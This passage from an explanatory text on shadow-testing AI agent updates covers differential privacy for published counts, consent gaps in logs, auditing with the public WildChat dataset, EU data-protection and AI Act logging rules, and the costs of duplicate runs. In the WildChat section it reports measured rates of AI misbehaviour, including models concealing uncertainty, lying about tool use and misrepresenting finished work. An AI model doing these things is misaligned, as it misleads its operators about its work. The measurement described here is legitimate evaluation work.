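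The shop could go further and let a judge model do all the grading, so that people see only totals. Williams and colleagues report only aggregate rates and statistical comparisons. But then nobody would notice when the judge is wrong. Reviewers still have to label several hundred conversations to correct the judge's bias, and they can't investigate a new kind of fault from its count alone.

Totals can also reveal something about one person. Suppose the shop publishes that it refused refunds to 14 customers for suspected fraud, then corrects the total to 13 after one customer closes her account. Anyone who knows that she left can infer that the shop suspected her.

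### Adding noise to a count

*Differential privacy* prevents this kind of inference by adding random noise to each published result. Let D be the log, D′ the same log without one customer, and M the procedure that produces the published number. M is differentially private if, for every such pair of logs and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. Here ε is a privacy setting, unrelated to the randomness and exploration rates that used this letter earlier. With ε = 1, including a customer can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely, or as unlikely, as leaving her out.

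For a count, the usual method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and equal tails on both sides. Its scale is

b = Δ / ε

where Δ is the most that one customer could change the count. About 95% of the time, the noise is between −3b and 3b.

In the earlier paired test, only the candidate was wrong in 110 conversations. If every customer can write only once, Δ is 1, and the published figure will usually lie between 107 and 113. This error is small compared with the sampling variation, which is about 10 for a count of this size.

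But 40 of those errors came from one wholesaler. To hide whether the wholesaler is in the log, the noise has to cover a change of 40. The published figure could then easily be anywhere from −10 to 230, so one heavy user makes the count useless. The shop can avoid this by limiting how many errors it counts per customer. The table assumes ε = 1 and that the other 70 errors came from 70 different customers.

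| Most errors counted per customer | Count before noise | Usual range after noise |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 110 | −10 to 230 |
| 5 | 75 | 60 to 90 |
| 1 | 71 | 68 to 74 |

With a limit of 1, the shop counts how many customers the candidate's errors affected, rather than how many errors it made. This is arguably the better measure for the shop, because the wholesaler's 40 errors probably had one cause. The shop has to choose the limit in advance, because setting it to the largest number found in the log would reveal information about the wholesaler.

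Repeated publication weakens the protection, because under the simplest accounting the values of ε add up. If the shop wants a total ε of 1 over a year of weekly counts, each count gets an ε of 1/52. Even with a limit of one error per customer, the noise in each count can then easily reach 156 in either direction.

The method also suits rare harms poorly. If 100,000 customers write once each and the noisy count of address leaks comes out at exactly zero, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate rises from 3 to 3.6 per 100,000. That is tolerable, but the shop has decided that a single confirmed leak stops the release, and a noisy count hides the difference between none and one on purpose. The shop should therefore use exact counts for its alarms and add noise only to figures that leave the team. (The noise does nothing to protect the stored conversations themselves.)

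### People missing from the log

Asking customers for permission respects their wishes most directly, but the customers who agree may not be typical. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They also left out Temporary Chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, API traffic, Codex and OpenAI's own employees. They excluded conversations with file attachments because their software couldn't process them.

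The published rates don't cover these conversations, which could easily differ from the ones they do cover. People may choose a temporary chat because they want to ask about an illness or a crime. API requests often come from other companies' programs, with instructions that few ChatGPT users would write. When someone attaches a long contract, a model has more chances to invent a clause.

Forecasts can look accurate despite such gaps, because the forecast and the later check use the same kind of conversation. Suppose 20% of the shop's conversations come from customers who refuse permission. The candidate makes false claims in 10 of every 100,000 conversations with customers who agree, and in 50 of every 100,000 with those who refuse. The overall rate is

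0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 18 per 100,000

The shop forecasts 10, measures 10 after the release, and concludes that its method works. If it knows nothing about the customers who refused, the log shows only that the overall rate is between 8 and 20,008 per 100,000. The upper figure is implausible, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about people the shop can't observe.

The shop can correct for differences in the kinds of request. If gift questions make up 5% of all conversations but only 3% of the logged ones, it can give the logged gift questions more weight. This doesn't help if customers who refuse permission ask about gifts differently. During the canary release, the shop can also compare customers who agreed with those who refused, using figures it needs anyway to run the service, such as total refunds and complaints. If complaints rise only among customers who refused, the shadow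 run missed a problem.

The missing group can also change between releases. Williams and colleagues list privacy updates among the things that can make past traffic unrepresentative. If the shop switches from opt-out to opt-in consent, its measured fault rate may change even if the agent stays the same.

### Public conversations as a substitute

This problem is worse for outside auditors, because they usually have no access to private logs. Williams and colleagues tested whether auditors could use a public dataset called WildChat instead. Its creators gave people free access to ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, if they explicitly agreed to have their anonymised conversations published. The dataset contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024.

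The researchers drew 100,000 of these conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply. They compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with the real rates after each model's release. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private traffic. Predictions from WildChat of which of two models would show a given fault less often were right 63.9% of the time, which is clearly better than guessing but would still mislead an auditor in more than a third of cases.

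Auditors also can't normally read a model's private reasoning, which the graders used to detect misaligned behaviour. Without it, the average error for those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be chance. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the analysis with five models and found that losing the reasoning raised the error most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This is unsurprising, since a confident reply looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

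WildChat can reveal faults that didn't exist when people wrote the conversations. GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often in the WildChat replay as it did in real use, although no model in the dataset had done this.

The results are much worse for agents. In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic work, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors probably explain most of that figure, because the average error in the same study is only 3.6 for a group of eight categories that includes all six. Even so, the conversations are a poor match for an agent that handles refunds. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have no more than two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

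The main advantage for auditors is being able to put the same conversations to models from competing companies, which don't share their private traffic with each other. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any behaviour it considered misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented scenarios, the two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that this may mean only that both methods measure general quality, and they warn that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Switching to an older OpenAI judge reversed only five of 105 pairs, but both judges could share the same bias.

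An auditor could therefore use WildChat to find out which chat failures are common and to question a company's published failure rates if they differ from WildChat's by a factor of ten. WildChat is too imprecise to show whether an update made a model slightly worse. To audit the shop's agent, someone would need conversations collected with consent that include orders, tools and refunds, and would have to check the results against real service at least once.

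### Data protection in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any log that the shop can link to a person. The most relevant principles are in Article 5. Under *purpose limitation*, a company must collect personal data for specific purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Under *data minimisation*, it may use only the data those purposes require. The company also may not keep data in identifiable form longer than necessary, although the GDPR sets no fixed period.

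The lamp customer wrote to the shop for help with her order. If the shop wants to use her message to test another agent, it should explain this when it collects the message, or be able to show that the new use is compatible with the original one. Compatibility depends on factors such as the context in which she wrote, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect her, and whether there are safeguards like pseudonymisation. The shop also needs a legal basis, such as her consent or a legitimate interest that her own interests don't outweigh.

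The shop can use its sample-size calculations to decide how much data is necessary. If 10,000 conversations are enough to detect the difference it cares about, it will struggle to justify keeping 100,000. The same calculation supports a much larger log for detecting address leaks, but only of the fields that would show one.

These rules may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on October 21 that the member states had agreed on their negotiating position. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a new article would expressly allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when they process personal data to develop or operate AI. That would probably make shadow runs easier to justify without consent. But it isn't law, and the European Parliament isn't expected to settle its position until February 2027. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital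 Omnibus* (White) reports that the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data, so pseudonymised logs would get no general exemption.

### Logging under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds record-keeping duties only for systems it classes as high-risk. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count, but the shop's refund agent probably wouldn't. Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help monitor the system in use.

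Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires companies that provide such systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of organisations that use them. Both articles allow exceptions under other laws, in particular data-protection law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems already in service on those dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, so an update could bring an older agent under the logging duties. Replacing the model might count as a significant change, but rewording two sentences of instructions probably wouldn't. A side-by-side log would help the operator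 judge how much the update had changed the agent's behavior.

The Act doesn't give operators a general reason to store everything. Article 12 requires logs of relevant events, which need not include the full text needed for a replay. The six-month minimum covers logs the high-risk system generates, and it is doubtful that these include the output of a candidate that nobody has put into service.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

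In a copyright infringement lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other news organisations, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025 to preserve its logs. The order, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, covered "all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", including conversations.

The judge wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, as MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports. Replay has the same selection problem, since the chats people delete may differ from the ones they keep.

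The order covered ChatGPT's free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It overrode OpenAI's promise to remove deleted chats within 30 days. Enterprise and education accounts were exempt.

The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on October 9 in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, ended OpenAI's duty to save new data as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving output from accounts linked to web domains that the news organisations had identified, wherever those accounts were.

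OpenAI said in October 2025 that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the saved data, and that the company could use it only to meet legal obligations. OpenAI had to store months of deleted conversations but couldn't use them to test a model.

### When one rule says keep and another says delete

A European customer who deleted a chat in June 2025 had a right to erasure under the GDPR. That right has exceptions for duties under EU or national law and for legal claims. A US court order isn't a duty under EU law, and it is debatable whether the exception for legal claims covers the chats of millions of people uninvolved in the lawsuit. OpenAI's only answer to whether the order violated the GDPR was that it had to follow the law and that the demand didn't match its privacy standards. The October agreement removed most of this conflict by releasing the European data from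 the order.

EU rules can also conflict. The AI Act's six-month minimum doesn't apply where data-protection law provides otherwise, and under Regulation 2026/1744 the Act doesn't affect the GDPR, with limited exceptions. But the GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for duties under EU law, such as the six-month minimum. If a job applicant asks for deletion three months after a high-risk agent screened her, the operator can cite the AI Act to keep her data or the GDPR to delete it. The most defensible answer is probably to keep the short record of events that the AI Act requires and delete the rest, including the full text and anything a candidate agent wrote about her.

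Under the 2026 regulation, the EU's AI Office may also order operators under its supervision to keep any data it considers necessary to assess whether they comply with the Act. An operator that normally deletes everything after 30 days should therefore be able to suspend deletion for particular records. It should store those records separately so that they aren't replayed just because they had to be kept.

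It helps the shop to keep the event record, the replayable text and the totals separate from the start. Suppose the lamp customer asks on October 20 to have her October 12 conversation deleted. The shop has to find the old agent's record, the candidate's record, the judge's comments, any copy in the simulator's database and any test case based on her complaint. All of these should carry the same conversation number, or the shop will miss some.

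If the shop has already added both agents' grades for the customer's deleted conversation to its totals, it can leave the totals as they are. Otherwise, the conversation drops out of the comparison. Customers may be more likely to ask for deletion after being treated badly, so losing their conversations could make the old agent, which served them, look better than it was. The shop should therefore grade each conversation promptly. Even if it does, it won't be able to record whether she made a second claim by November 11.

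## What duplicate running costs

A shadow run means paying for a second agent whose work no customer uses. The extra cost is

C = s × N × (r + g + k)

where N is the number of conversations and s is the share of them that the operator duplicates. For each duplicated conversation, r is the cost of running the candidate, g the cost of grading both agents' outputs, and k the cost of storing the record.

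Suppose the old agent costs $0.20 a conversation, the candidate costs $0.30, and grading both outputs costs $0.10. The shop already pays $20,000 a week for the old agent. Duplicating every conversation adds

100,000 × ($0.30 + $0.10) = $40,000

so the weekly bill triples. Duplicating 5% of conversations adds only $2,000. A second copy of the old agent, which the shop needs to measure the noise floor, adds at least another $0.20 per duplicated conversation.

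This calculation leaves out storage because it is cheap. If a full record takes 200 kilobytes, a week of records takes about 20 gigabytes. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists storage for searchable files at $0.10 per gigabyte per day. At that rate, keeping the week's records for a year would cost about $700, or 0.7 cents per conversation.

Operators are vague about their costs. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misbehaviour whenever outside users run it with tools, and describes the compute cost as "significant" without giving an amount. That cost is for monitoring alone, since no second agent runs.

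Running both models on all 54,218 coding tasks in OpenAI's comparison of Astra and Sol would cost about $63,000. This is a rough estimate based on list prices in Anthropic's *Pricing*, where an example one-hour coding session costs $0.58. The real tasks may have been much longer, and the estimate leaves out the cost of the model that simulated the tools.

### How much precision the money buys

Halving an estimate's margin of error takes four times as many conversations, and so costs four times as much. The table shows the results to expect from one week of duplication. The margins of error assume that the agents' mistakes vary as they did in the paired test on 10,000 conversations. The last two columns assume one forbidden refund per 1,000 conversations and two address leaks per 100,000.

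| Share duplicated | Extra cost | 95% margin for the gap in error rates | Expected forbidden refunds | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $400 | ±0.81 points | 1 | 2% |
| 5% | $2,000 | ±0.36 points | 5 | 10% |
| 20% | $8,000 | ±0.18 points | 20 | 33% |
| 100% | $40,000 | ±0.08 points | 100 | 86% |

A 5% sample is good value for finding forbidden refunds. It has a 99% chance of including at least one, and at $40 each these refunds would cost the shop $4,000 a week after release. Address leaks are harder to find, and even full duplication has a 14% chance of showing none in a week. Detecting a doubling of the leak rate would take 2.35 million conversations and cost $940,000.

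### Batches and caching

An agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so in six steps it might read 100,000 tokens and write 10,000. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so this conversation would cost $0.30 on either. The table shows the price with each discount. The cached price assumes that 80,000 of the input tokens repeat earlier text.

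| How the shop runs the model | Cost of the conversation | Longest wait for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | $0.30 | Usually seconds |
| Immediately, with caching | $0.16 | Usually seconds |
| OpenAI background request, 2-hour window | $0.21 | 2 hours |
| OpenAI background request, 8-hour window | $0.18 | 8 hours |
| Batch, at either company | $0.15 | 24 hours |

Batches suit single-turn replays but are awkward for whole conversations. The shop has to answer each of the candidate's tool calls before the next step can begin, so a six-step conversation needs six batches. According to Anthropic's *Batch processing*, most batches finish within an hour, but a request still waiting after 24 hours expires. The conversation could therefore take anything from a few hours to several days. The candidate also has to work from saved records, because the live ones will have changed. The run doesn't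 show how fast the candidate would answer a customer.

Running the candidate in batches keeps it from using up the old agent's quota. OpenAI's *Batch API* describes a separate pool of rate limits for batches, and Anthropic's batches don't count towards the limits on live requests. But Anthropic stores a batch's inputs and outputs for up to 29 days unless the customer deletes them sooner. A shop that has promised to delete conversations within a day would have to delete its batches within that time too.

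Caching makes repeated text much cheaper. For Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, rereading cached text costs 5% of the normal input price. Storing it costs 25% extra and keeps it available for five minutes at Anthropic and 30 minutes at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* advertises savings of up to about 97% on long prompts. Caching does not reduce the price of output. In Anthropic's one-hour coding session, caching four fifths of the input lowers the total by 26%, from $0.58 to $0.428.

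The shop can combine the two discounts, but the cached text may expire before the next batch in the same conversation begins. Longer storage costs more. Anthropic charges twice the normal input price for an hour, and OpenAI charges 2.5 times for 12 hours. Anthropic reports that customers who use batches typically get cache hit rates between 30% and 98%. Caching can change an agent's actions, so a candidate that runs on an unpredictable mix of cached and uncached text may behave differently from the same candidate in service.

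### Running and grading less

The shop can also end the candidate's run at the divergence point. This saves little on short conversations. If the agents agree at 95% of steps, the average run still lasts 5.3 of the six steps. In a 200-step coding task with 99% agreement, the average run would end after 87 steps and use about 70% fewer input tokens, because the later steps resend the most text. However, the operator would not see what the candidate does next, including faults such as the repeated retries that Qin and colleagues found in their robot arm.

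Grading costs are easier to cut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per token as its Haiku 5.5. If a judge reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500 per case, Fable costs 10 cents and Haiku about an eighth of a cent. If Haiku reads every case and passes the 15% it finds doubtful to Fable, the average cost of grading falls to 1.6 cents per case, which saves about $8,400 a week under full duplication.

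Fable checks only the cases that Haiku flags, so it can't catch the faults that Haiku misses. If Haiku catches 80% of faults and Fable catches 90% of those, together they catch only 72%. The shop should therefore also send Fable a small random sample of the cases Haiku didn't flag, to estimate how many faults Haiku misses.

Pal and colleagues considered a similar arrangement for Uber's filter. A quick comparison with stored examples would settle the clear cases, and a language model would decide the rest. The combination classified requests well, but Uber would have had to maintain both systems, so the company chose a single small model with a median response time of 95 milliseconds. Every request has to wait for Uber's filter, so the filter can't use a slow judge. Nobody waits for the grades in a shadow run, so the shop can use a much more expensive judge, and a cheap first check would then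 save it more money.

### Which conversations to duplicate

The shop can get more from the same budget by duplicating some kinds of conversation more often than others. Let N_h be the number of conversations in group h, σ_h the standard deviation of whatever the shop is measuring, and c_h the cost of duplicating one conversation. If the shop samples n_h conversations from each group, the variance of its estimated total is

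Σ N_h² σ_h² / n_h

One more conversation from group h reduces this by about N_h² σ_h² / n_h² and costs c_h. The shop gets the most precision when an extra dollar buys the same reduction in every group, which happens when

n_h is proportional to N_h × σ_h / √c_h

Suppose the shop has $2,000 to spend on estimating how much more money the candidate would wrongly pay out than the old agent. The table compares a flat 5% sample with the sample sizes set by the rule, each costing the full $2,000.

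| Group | Conversations a week | Standard deviation | Cost of each | Flat 5% sample | Sample by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order questions | 80,000 | $0.50 | $0.25 | 4,000 | 563 |
| Ordinary refund requests | 18,000 | $8 | $1.00 | 900 | 1,014 |
| Large claims | 2,000 | $60 | $1.00 | 100 | 845 |

If the shop weights each group by its share of real traffic, it can estimate the weekly difference to within about $25,000 from the flat sample and about $12,000 from the rule's sample. Matching the rule's precision with a flat sample would take about four times the budget. Even a $12,000 margin is too wide to reveal the $4,000 a week in forbidden refunds, which the shop can detect more easily by counting them.

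The shop has to estimate the standard deviations from a small pilot run. If the pilot happens to find no differences among order questions, the rule will give that group no sample, so the shop should set a minimum for every group. The rule also makes unexpected faults among the order questions harder to find, as any oversampling of other groups would.

### Tools, reviewers and the old agent

Tools can add charges. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, so a candidate that searches three times in a conversation adds $0.03. OpenAI charges $0.03 to run a small container for 20 minutes, which might be enough for a copy of the shop's order system. Its largest container costs $1.92, more than six times the candidate's own price.

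People can cost as much as the models. Suppose the agents act differently in 7% of conversations, and a reviewer paid $60 an hour takes three minutes to judge each difference. Full duplication would produce 7,000 differences a week, and reviewing them would take 350 hours and cost $21,000. A 5% sample would take about 18 hours to review. Engineers also have to update the interceptor and the copied systems whenever the shop adds or changes a tool.

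A rollback is possible only if the old agent still works. If the shop pays for its model by the token, an idle old agent costs almost nothing, though someone has to keep its prompts, tools and memory compatible with the shop's current systems. A company that runs models on its own servers may have to pay for idle hardware. An older model can also cost more to use than a newer one. Anthropic charges $15 per million input tokens for Opus 4.1 and $4 for Opus 5.5, so if a small group of customers stays on the old agent for comparison, each of their conversations may cost more than other customers' conversations.

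### The cost of waiting

While the test runs, customers continue to use the old agent, which may be worse. Suppose the candidate resolves two more conversations in every hundred, and each of these saves the shop $10 in staff time. That is worth $20,000 a week. The candidate costs $10,000 a week more to run, so every week of delay costs the shop $10,000. (The forbidden refunds would reduce this gain by $4,000 a week.)

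Duplicating a smaller share of traffic can cost more in total because collecting enough conversations takes longer. If the shop needs 10,000 duplicated conversations, they cost $4,000 at any share. Collecting them takes two weeks at 5%, a delay that costs $20,000, compared with 17 hours and $1,000 at 100%. But a single day may be unusual, and a test on a Tuesday won't reveal a fault that appears when payments slow down on Friday evenings. The shop could instead replay 10,000 stored requests from the past month, which would cover more varied days but wouldn't test the candidate under live load.

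The shop can use the same figures to decide when to stop shadow running. Another week at 5% costs $12,000, including the cost of delay. If that week has a 10% chance of revealing a fault that would otherwise cost $4,000 a week for ten weeks, the expected saving is only $4,000, so the shop should move on to a canary release. The answer could be different for address leaks, because the harm to one customer may be very large and is hard to express in dollars.

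### Falling model prices

Duplicate running should get cheaper as models do. The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years, according to an estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye's (2026) analysis for the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

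The cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If a refund agent needs only the abilities that models had two years ago, the slower rate is the better guide, and the shop's $40,000 would fall to about $8,500 in a year. Roodman and Bye caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

The shop gets these savings only by switching to newer models. It can't put a cheaper model in the candidate's place, because that would be a different agent that needs its own test. It can replace the judge or the tool simulator, but it would have to check a new judge against human labels before comparing its grades with the old judge's. Operators may also spend the savings on more capable models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running frontier models is rising 3-fold to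 18-fold a year, even though a fixed level of performance gets cheaper.

Reviewers' wages are unlikely to fall with model prices. If the model costs of full duplication dropped to $8,500 a week while reviewing still cost $21,000, reviewing would make up 71% of the total, up from 34%. The shop would then save more by filtering out harmless differences before anyone reads them than by finding a cheaper way to run the candidate.
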